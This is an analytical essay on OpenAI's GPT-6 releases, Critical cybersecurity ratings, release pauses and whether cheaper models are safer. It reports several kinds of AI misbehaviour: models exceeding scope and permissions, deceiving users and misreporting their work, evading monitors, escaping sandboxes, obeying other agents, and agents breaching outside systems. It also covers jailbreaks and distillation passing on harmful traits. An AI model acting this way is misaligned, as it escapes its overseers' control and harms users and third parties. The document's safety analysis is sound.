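OpenAI had warned in August that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, which was then in development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. Under the rules OpenAI set out in 2025, a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release, since it could do damage before any customer used it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's safeguards for the model. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra and monitored every internal run in which it used tools, with staff on call to stop it. New versions had to pass behavioural tests before staff could use them widely. For customer use, OpenAI added a monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself, alongside the filters for misuse by people. This monitor runs whenever Astra uses tools, and OpenAI said it required significant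 computing power.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But it was also harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

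### GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI rated both of the cheaper GPT-6 models High in cybersecurity and biology, and below High in AI self-improvement. It had given their GPT-5.6 predecessors the same ratings, so it reused their safeguards. GPT-5.6 Luna lacked activation classifiers, so GPT-6 Luna probably lacks them too.

Because Astra was over the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI could not extend a rule-out from it to the cheaper models. It went back to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had placed below Critical in July, and found that GPT-6 Sol performed about as well without a clear improvement. GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-6 Sol. With T as the Critical threshold, the argument is:

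D(GPT-6 Luna) ≤ D(GPT-6 Sol) ≈ D(GPT-5.6 Sol) < T

The hacking tests support it fairly well:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using recently disclosed flaws | 31.5% | Not given | 5.5% | 0% |
| Finding flaws in browser software | 85.4% | 79.1% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Attacks using known flaws (ExploitGym) | Not given | 30.3% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
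| Defeating sandbox defences | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

These are the models' highest scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol used many more tokens to reach its score. When both models used about the same number of tokens on ExploitGym, GPT-6 Sol did better, and it costs less than half as much per token. An attacker with a small budget might therefore get more from GPT-6 Sol, even though it is no more capable at its best. This doesn't undermine the rule-out, because the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do however much is spent.

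OpenAI could also now compare the cheaper models with a model it knew to be Critical. GPT-6 Sol is far behind Astra on the first and last tests. That makes it much less likely that OpenAI missed a Critical model, although the threshold could lie anywhere between the two models.

In biology, OpenAI used a stricter rule than in July for carrying over a result. It did not test GPT-6 Luna for Critical ability because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for High. GPT-6 Sol would not have qualified for this exemption, because it scored 44.4% at fixing published laboratory procedures, above the 43.5% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol separately.

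GPT-6 Sol stayed below all four Critical thresholds in biology but did slightly better than Astra on two of the tests. On one of these, predicting whether a virus shell would assemble and carry its contents, Sol scored 0.534 and Astra 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. The difference is tiny, but it shows why OpenAI was right to test Sol directly rather than assume the flagship would score higher on every test.

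GPT-6 Luna handled 98.5% of severe biological requests safely, up from 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna. But on difficult cybersecurity conversations taken from real use, its safety score fell from 98.6% to 95.1%. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to catch what the model fails to refuse, so the drop is a reason to want more evidence about Luna's filters in particular.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

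GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that OpenAI's internal tests also found problems with deception. The model could continue a task or use outside tools without permission.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave the news agency AFP much the same reason. According to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, she said the model did not quite meet the standard for respecting its scope and permissions or for telling users what work it had done.

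OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model's behaviour had changed, not because it had crossed a capability threshold. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably Critical in cybersecurity, but so was GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for more than three weeks. OpenAI had therefore already accepted that it could sell a model at that level with the right protections.

Behaviour still matters under the framework, because OpenAI can release a Critical model only if the safeguards make severe harm sufficiently unlikely. OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as its main protection against harmful actions by the model, with monitoring as the second layer. If a new version is equally capable but oversteps its instructions more often, the main protection is weaker, and so is the case for release. A developer could therefore reach the same decision under the framework without a separate rule about behaviour.

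OpenAI also had recent reasons to worry about agents exceeding their instructions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* lists several. In July its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its test agents browsed websites of US federal agencies without authorisation and tried to get into one of them. Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for being slow to report a June intrusion into a public health portal. On 20 September an agent reached the internet without permission and ran for about two and a half hours, although monitoring caught the incident quickly.

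On the day OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute said that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had broken safety rules more often in testing than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to Thanh Niên.

AISI's result seems to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra was better aligned than Sol. Both findings could be true if AISI tested situations unlike the internal coding tasks in OpenAI's simulation. But if OpenAI withheld Astra because of scope, AISI's result is evidence of a similar weakness in Sol, which stayed on the market.

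### GPT-6.1 Sol's price and performance

OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Sol offered "near-Astra intelligence" for a fifth of the price. The table lists prices per million tokens from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. It also includes GPT-6.1 Terra, released a month later, for comparison. Cached input is previously sent text that a customer uses again.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
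| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $0.05 | $5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

The evidence for the "near-Astra" description comes from OpenAI's own tests. GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and beat GPT-6 Sol by 6.4 percentage points. On a computer-use test, it came within 2.1 points of Astra at about one-seventh of the cost per task.

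GPT-6.1 Sol was further behind Astra in scientific work. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that it more than doubled GPT-6 Sol's score on a test of writing code for research, but Astra still came first with 68.1%. The average task cost $5.47 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $23.80 with Astra, a little over four times as much. Astra's standard prices are five times as high, so GPT-6.1 Sol probably used more tokens per task.

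Paying ChatGPT users could use GPT-6.1 Sol immediately in Codex and ChatGPT Work, but not in ordinary chats. Developers could buy access through the API. Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* notes that Plus subscribers also had GPT-6 Astra in Codex and ChatGPT Work. The new model mainly let them do similar work more cheaply.

### Which test the smaller model passed

OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6.1 Sol was that it respected users' intentions and safety restrictions more reliably than GPT-6 Sol, and was more open about its limitations. Its published failure rates support this:

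| Behaviour | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed a safety stress test while operating a computer | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Tried to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |
| Tried to bypass an automated safety reviewer | None seen | None seen | None seen |

OpenAI chose difficult cases for the stress test, and the warnings mostly concerned low-stakes situations, so customers should see much lower rates. GPT-6.1 Sol failed the test about a quarter as often as GPT-6 Sol.

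The table's last column is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was selling, not the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Readers could easily confuse the two and conclude that the withheld model behaved better than the smaller one. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests, the table can't show whether the smaller model passed a test that the withheld one failed.

The figures make it unlikely that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding a single limit, applied to all models, on how often a model may try to get round a warning. GPT-6 Sol was on sale with a rate of 64.4%, so the limit would have to be at least that high. GPT-6.1 Astra's rate would then have to be above 64.4%, nearly four times that of the previous Astra. That's possible, but Jain's description of a model that fell somewhat short suggests a smaller deterioration. GPT-6.1 Astra may also have failed on something this test doesn't measure.

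OpenAI more likely compared each model with its own predecessor. GPT-6.1 Sol overstepped less than GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at keeping within limits. OpenAI made the same kind of comparison in October, when it said that GPT-6.1 Terra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope.

Under this standard, customers who switch from the old model to the new one get a better-behaved model, and withholding GPT-6.1 Sol would have left them with GPT-6 Sol. But the standard is easier to pass for a model with a bad predecessor. If GPT-6.1 Astra's rate had risen from 17.4% to 20%, it would have failed the comparison, and OpenAI would have withheld it while releasing GPT-6.1 Sol, which had a worse rate of 23.5%.

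OpenAI may also have held the larger model to a stricter standard because it could do more damage when it overstepped. That would make sense for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which differed greatly in hacking ability. It is harder to justify for GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra. A customer who gives Sol control of a computer for that reason exposes the same files and accounts as they would with Astra.

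Small differences between the models' behaviour also depended on the test. When GPT-6 models came across messages from other agents urging them to do something unauthorised, GPT-6 Sol, the middle model, did it in 11% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, and GPT-6 Luna, the least capable of the three, did it in none. These rates cover only the cases where a model found the messages, which Luna did less often than the others.

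### GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheap model at Critical

The clearest case of a cheap model reaching the flagship's risk category came in October. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI placed Terra in the same cybersecurity category as GPT-6 Astra and kept the protections it had built for Astra. Terra cost a tenth as much per token, and OpenAI said it performed on par with Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks.

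Astra had gone on sale only 53 days before OpenAI published Terra's safety report. At the yearly thirteenfold fall in prices that Epoch AI estimated for a fixed level of general ability, the price would have dropped by about a third in that time:

13^(53/365) ≈ 1.45, and 1 − 1/1.45 ≈ 31%

The price of a Critical model fell by 90%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the speed of the decline, because Critical covers everything above a threshold, and Astra could be far above it while Terra is only just over. Even so, a defender who had assumed that only expensive models would be dangerous would have had less than two months to prepare.

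GPT-6.1 Sol's cybersecurity rating is less certain than Terra's. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol over Terra for the most complex coding. If hacking ability followed coding ability, then D(GPT-6.1 Sol) ≥ D(GPT-6.1 Terra) ≥ T, and Sol would be Critical as well. But Terra beat Sol on the test of writing code for research, so which model is stronger depends on the task. The comparison is a good reason to give GPT-6.1 Sol protections as strong as Terra's, but it doesn't establish Sol's rating.

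OpenAI chose Terra's safeguards based on its absolute capability, not its rank in the range. Going by rank would have given Terra lighter safeguards, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were both above it. Monitoring takes up a larger share of Terra's price than of Astra's, because the cost of monitoring doesn't fall with the model's price. If monitoring a million output tokens cost $1, that would be 2% of what customers pay for those tokens with Astra, 10% with GPT-6.1 Sol, 20% with Terra and 200% with GPT-6 Luna. A developer that sells very cheap models will be tempted to monitor them less, and it can give a dangerous model Astra's protections only if the model's price can cover them.

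OpenAI set different access rules for models it rated Critical. It sold Terra to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and through its API. In November it also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had trained for security work, but Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that only selected security companies and trusted defenders could use it at first. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working attacks for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system that most servers use.

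The two models differ in what they will agree to do. OpenAI hasn't trained Terra to help with attacks, while a security model is useful largely because it refuses less. An earlier pair gives an idea of the size of this effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports the share of sensitive security requests that each version of the model completed:

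| Version | Who could use it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Everyone | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the extra filters | Approved defenders (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users doing more advanced work (Daybreak Red) | 95% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because the model's training still led it to refuse. This is encouraging as long as Terra keeps refusing. If someone finds a reliable jailbreak, Terra's low price will make large-scale misuse cheaper than it would be with Astra.

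Restrictions also hinder defenders. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio welcomed the two tiers partly because the people who responded to the Hugging Face attack had been unable to use frontier models. OpenAI extended the lower tier to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so approved defenders can use these cheap models with fewer refusals.

OpenAI's reporting had also changed since GPT-4.1. By November, it was no longer reasonable to say that a cheaper OpenAI model needed no safety report because it wasn't frontier. OpenAI published Terra's results as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with separate sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and alignment. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) did the same for an October update to two models that were only 15 days old. In November, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered the new Astra and the new Sol together.

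### What a pause on the most capable models leaves out

After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI partly paused training of what it called its "most capable models". Under that wording, whether the pause covered a model depended on how it ranked against OpenAI's other models, and the pause concerned development more than sales. The release of GPT-6.1 Sol nine days after the incident was consistent with the pause.

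Anthropic's November pause applied to the general release of new advanced models, so the company could still train them.

OpenAI's framework contains another kind of stop. When a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. This rule takes no account of rank, so the three restrictions treat cheap models quite differently:

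| Restriction | What it stops | A model like GPT-6 Luna | A model like GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Some development of the "most capable models" | Free to go ahead | Unclear, since it matches the flagship on some tasks only |
| Anthropic's November pause | General release of new advanced models | Free to go ahead | Unclear, since "advanced" could refer to rank or to ability |
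| OpenAI's rule at Critical | Further development until safeguards are specified | Free to go ahead, because it is below Critical | Stopped until the safeguards are specified |

There is a good case for leaving most smaller models out of a pause on training. The danger during training is that an agent gets past its controls without staff noticing. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Sol is much less able to do this than Astra. It defeated one of 22 sandbox defences, while Astra defeated ten. It was also easier to monitor. When OpenAI told the models to write their reasoning in a particular way, GPT-6 Sol managed it 23.2% of the time and Astra 60.9%, for reasoning of similar length.

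Pausing releases of smaller models has another drawback, because it keeps their predecessors on sale. If OpenAI had stopped all releases on 28 September, its customers would have kept using GPT-6 Sol, which had a 17.4% failure rate on the stress test, compared with 4.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. A company may also find it easier to hold back its flagship if it can still earn money from cheaper models, though that money also helps pay for the next flagship.

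One argument against exempting smaller models from a pause is that a weaker model can be more likely to misbehave. In the test with messages from other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 52% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, never did. A pause based on capability rank would have exempted Sol. A model like Sol can still do harm on poorly protected systems, where it doesn't need Astra's skill.

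A pause by rank also limits how capable the best model can become without limiting how cheap that capability gets. If every developer had stopped at GPT-6 Astra in September but kept improving its cheaper models, Terra could still have arrived in October with a Critical rating, at a tenth of Astra's price. That may be acceptable if the purpose of the pause is to avoid losing control of ever stronger systems, but the pause fails if its purpose is to give defenders time to repair their software, because many more attackers can afford Terra than Astra.

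A developer could avoid much of this problem by exempting models based on their test results. It might let work continue on any model that is below Critical, rarely defeats a sandbox and behaves no worse than the model it replaces. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol would probably have qualified in September. Terra would have had to wait for Astra's safeguards, regardless of its price.

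## Whether a weaker, cheaper model is a safer one to release

GPT-6.1 Terra got the same protections as a model ten times its price because both were over the Critical threshold. For most cheaper models, however, developers have reasoned that a weaker model needs less testing, less reporting or fewer safeguards. Research from 2025 and 2026 partly supports this reasoning, finding that a weaker model is usually less likely to succeed at a dangerous task on any one attempt. But the same money buys more attempts with a cheaper model, and weaker models don't reliably behave better.

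### What a smaller model lacks

Small models know fewer rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) explains this by noting that some facts, such as an organisation's founding year, can't be worked out from others, so a model knows them only if it has stored them. If the plausible range covers about 500 years, recording the right one takes about 9 bits (2⁹ = 512), and better training methods can't reduce that. The number of such facts a model stores therefore rises with its parameter count.

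This is a good reason to expect small models to be weaker in biology than their reasoning scores suggest, since making a weapon requires many obscure details. But the facts in question were not dangerous, and a developer could devote most of a small model's limited capacity to virology. A model with web access can also look up facts it hasn't stored.

Small models also complete fewer long tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) cites results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 jobs that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The best systems complete 87.4% of them and the strongest small models 28.8%. "Small" here means under about 10 billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer device, so the gap between a commercial model like GPT-6 Luna and its developer's flagship may be narrower. These results matter for release decisions because a serious cyberattack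 also requires a long chain of steps.

### Time for defenders

A cheap model usually arrives after a stronger one has shown what is possible. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks using this time to prepare is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop the capability from spreading. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue similarly that controlling who has a capability becomes harder as more companies develop AI, and that such control also blocks good uses. They want society to adapt so that the same spread of a capability does less harm. In cybersecurity, that could mean using the stronger model to find and repair flaws before a cheap model can find them.

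*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models release as a game between an attacker and a defender, in which the release policy determines which generation of AI each side can use in each round. In the game, the capability gap between the two sides protects the defender. If so, delaying a release helps most when defenders have the new model and attackers don't. The game gives the defender an unrealistic advantage by showing it the attacker's progress, and it covers only one release cycle. Its capability figures are estimates, not measurements.

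Many defenders can't move quickly. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) predicts that well-resourced attackers will gain early, while defenders with little money or expertise will see limited benefits in the short term. A small hospital might need years to replace its old software, but Terra followed Astra within two months.

The argument from time is a reason to release a cheap model later than the flagship, but it doesn't justify lighter safeguards, which would make the capability easier to misuse before slower defenders are ready.

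### Four attempts for the price of one

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose a weaker model succeeds 10% of the time and a stronger one 30%, and an attempt with the stronger model costs four times as much. These success rates are invented, but the cost ratio is close to the one between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on research coding. For the price of one attempt with the stronger model, an attacker gets four with the weaker one:

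1 − 0.9⁴ = 1 − 0.6561 ≈ 34%

So the weaker model is slightly better value. This holds for larger budgets too, because each further payment multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 0.66 with the weaker model and by 0.70 with the stronger one. A lower price can make up for a much larger difference in ability. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs one-eightieth as much per token as Anthropic's top model. At that ratio, if both models used the same number of tokens per attempt, a model that succeeded only 1% of the time could make 80 attempts for the price of one by the top model, and would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

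The formula overstates the weaker model's chances in several common situations. The rates in this table are also invented, and the stronger model's single attempt still succeeds 30% of the time.

| Situation | Weaker model's chance with four attempts |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, each with a 10% chance | 34% |
| The model has a 50% chance against one target in five and none against the rest | 19% |
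| The developer blocks the account after 20% of failed attempts | 26% |
| The attacker can't recognise success and picks one attempt at random | 10% |
| The task is beyond the model | 0% |

In the second row, the model still succeeds 10% of the time on average, but four attempts at the same target tend to succeed or fail together. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when attempts are correlated, the formula gives only an upper limit, and the real figure can be far lower. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models from before September 2024 solved 3.8% of hard programming-contest problems per attempt. Within ten attempts, they solved 7.0%, compared with 19.6% in a simulation with independent attempts. Newer models solved 27.6% on the first attempt.

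Correlated failures protect a particular target better than they protect potential targets as a group. If the attacker in the second row makes each of the four attempts on a different target chosen at random, the chance of at least one success goes back up to 34%.

How easily attackers can recognise success depends on the field. A hacker usually knows at once, because the attack either gives access or doesn't. Someone following a flawed laboratory procedure might discover the flaw only after weeks of work, so cheap repeated attempts are probably less useful in biology. Developers can block attackers' accounts only if they host the model, and even then attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts.

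If anyone can already buy the stronger model, this calculation is only about the price of an attack. It matters to the release decision when the developer restricts the stronger model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Attackers might then run the cheaper model many times to gain the ability that the restriction was supposed to keep from them.

### How far attempts, longer runs and tools close the gap

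Suvarna and colleagues ran two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, and a much larger open model, GLM-5.2, 32 times on each task in two sets of command-line jobs. GLM-5.2 represented the frontier, although the best closed models were ahead of it. On the easier set, Tmax-9B solved 55.1% of the tasks per attempt and 84.0% at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 72.8% and 92.0% for GLM-5.2. On the harder set, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% at least once in 32 attempts, about the same share that GLM-5.2 solved in one attempt.

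These results also show that putting a benchmark average into the formula can overestimate how many tasks repeated attempts will solve. Tmax-9B averaged 31.5% per attempt on the harder set, but it never solved 38% of the tasks in 32 attempts. If it had a 31.5% chance on every task, 32 independent attempts would have solved practically all of them.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) reports a similar division between benchmarks. On three of them, the share of tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts differed by no more than 2.4 percentage points between the smallest and largest models. On LiveCodeBench, the source of the programming-contest problems, the smaller model often failed to produce a correct answer in any attempt.

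Small models were also worse at recognising success. For each task, Suvarna and colleagues gave every model the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and asked it to pick the one most likely to have worked. On the easier tasks, picking at random would have been right 42.0% of the time and picking perfectly 85.0%. Tmax-9B was right on 55.4% and GLM-5.2 on 64.6%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its own attempts successful when only one was. An attacker with an automatic check, such as whether a program crashes, wouldn't need the model's judgement.

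An attacker can also pay for one long attempt instead of many short ones. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This required no special skill from the user. At any fixed budget, though, each generation did better than the last. In other cybersecurity tests, AISI found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones.

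AISI compared models from different generations, not a flagship with cheaper models of the same generation. A small model released in late 2026 belongs to the newer generation and might also benefit from a long run.

These findings matter for testing even where only the price of an attack changes. About 8% of AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. If a developer gives the same number of tokens to its flagship and to a model at one-eightieth of the price, it spends one-eightieth as much on testing the cheaper model. Before concluding that a cheap model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer should test it with as many tokens as an attacker could afford.

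Extra spending may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on hacking challenges rose steadily with spending. When investigating an attack from recorded data, the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. But investigation is only one part of defence, and finding and repairing flaws may benefit from larger budgets, as hacking does.

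### Small models searching for software flaws

Better tools help weaker models most. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had models search a real program for security flaws that were not yet public. They compared a bare request with a detailed prompt plus a map of how the program's functions connect, and gave more weight to severe flaws. The prompt and map together raised the score by 86% for the small Gemma-4-31B, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for the low-cost Composer-2.5 and 2% for GPT-5.5, the frontier model in the test. The study didn't measure how much the prompt and the map each contributed. A model that started with a low score could also remain well behind after an 86% gain.

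Galea Curmi and Wilde also compared 24 combinations of model and software, which together found 265 confirmed flaws. Strong low-cost models found about as much as frontier models for roughly a tenth of the cost. Of the flaws, 14.3% were each found by only one model, and cheap models found some that more expensive models had missed. This weakens the marginal-risk argument that a cheap model adds nothing once a stronger one is on sale, because the cheap model may find different flaws even if it finds fewer overall.

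*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a wider range of software. The study tested ten cheap models on 95 known vulnerabilities in eight open-source projects, and a model got credit only if it identified the flaw's location, cause and effect. GPT-5.6 Luna did best, finding 65 in four passes. Three inexpensive models together found 70 in twelve passes in total for $66, about half the $128 that Luna's four passes cost. Results depended heavily on the programming language. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but 31% of those in C, the language of much of the internet's basic software.

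The design made the task easier than a real search. Simecek and colleagues told each model which files to examine, and every set of files contained a flaw. They could not measure false alarms, and because the flaws were all public, they might have been in the models' training data. All the authors had ties to AISLE, a company that sells vulnerability detection and whose system had originally found the flaws. They tested no frontier model, so the study shows what cheap models can find but not how far they trail frontier models.

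AISLE had already started an argument about this with a much smaller test. Anthropic's Mythos had found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight of the small models it tested also detected the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. But AISLE had first isolated the relevant code. The security company Semgrep reports in *Needles and haystacks* that none of the models it tested found the flaw when given the whole file, and none found it reliably when given only the function that contained it.

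*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that Semgrep's test included the flagships Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so its result doesn't show that small models are especially bad at this. False alarms are a more serious objection. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 18 correct detections in 18 cases, but also 12 false alarms in 18. At that rate, if one piece of code in a hundred had a flaw, the models would raise about 66 false alarms for each real flaw they found.

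AISLE responded with a scanner that searches an entire codebase without being told where to look. *System Over Model* reports that the scanner, using small models, repeatedly detected the same FreeBSD flaw and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This answers much of Semgrep's objection, though the account is AISLE's own. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested models on four WordPress plugins. The open model MiniMax detected flaws about as often as Gemini, while two self-hosted Qwen models generally did worse.

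All of these studies are about finding flaws, and none shows a cheap model turning a flaw into a working attack on a well-defended system. They are good evidence that cheap models can help attackers and defenders look for flaws, but weak evidence that any such model is near OpenAI's Critical threshold.

### What distillation passes on

A distilled model may acquire its teacher's dangerous abilities and faults along with its useful skills. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a student model picked up some of its teacher's benchmark performance even when it trained only on number sequences generated by the teacher. So a developer can't be sure what a student has learned by checking the topics in its training text. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) raises the concern that an open model could gain dangerous scientific ability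 from a frontier model's apparently harmless answers.

Distillation can also pass bad behaviour from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the teacher tended to take destructive actions, such as deletions. Keyword filters and an automated auditor failed to keep this tendency out of the student. After distillation, the student tended to take the destructive action when instructions were ambiguous, though it mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because the student's scores on two general tests hardly changed, going from 68.4% to 65.7% on one and from 70.4% to 73.2% on the other.

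*Imprinting* (2026) describes a similar effect when teachers gave correct answers to ordinary questions. A student whose teacher accepted the risk of harm to people came to accept it too, while a student with a more careful teacher chose the safer option. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students disproportionately copied their teachers' mistakes.

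Distillation doesn't copy everything a teacher model does. The number-sequence research also used teachers with a hidden trigger that made them refuse requests. The trigger worked almost perfectly in the teachers, but students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of it. Students could inherit much more of it when trained on the teachers' full probabilities for each next word.

A developer can't assume that a distilled model has inherited its teacher's good behaviour, or that it has lost the bad. When deciding whether to release the model, the developer will learn more from testing it in ambiguous situations than from inspecting its training data again.

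### Size and refusals

Evidence is mixed on whether smaller models refuse harmful requests less often. The clearest evidence that they do comes from *Code Red!* (2025), which tested models on harmful programming requests. Larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers, but the correlation with size was −0.27, so size accounted for about 7% of the variation (0.27² ≈ 0.07). *SAGE* (2025) found no apparent trend with size.

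Jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals, gave a similar result. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found a negligible correlation (+0.11) between model size and the attacks' average success rate. Larger models were somewhat easier to break with two of the more sophisticated attacks.

A model's developer seems to matter more to its safety than its size does. *Phare* (2025) tested whether models went along with users who wanted approval for harmful behaviour. GPT-4o mini resisted less well than GPT-4o, and Gemini Flash less well than Gemini Pro, but many of Anthropic's and Mistral's smaller models did as well as their larger ones or better. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals varied less within a model family, even across several generations and sizes, than between families, and attributed this mainly to safety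 training.

Most of these results come from models older than those now on sale, and many of the models were far smaller than a commercial Haiku or Luna. The results are still consistent with the mixed scores in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. A developer has to measure how well a small model refuses, and can't infer it from the model's size or the flagship's score.

The repeated-attempts formula also applies to refusals. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests, at random, someone who asked 80 times would have a 55% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Those 80 requests cost almost nothing on a very cheap model, so the developer needs to watch for repeated attempts by the same customer as well as check each answer.
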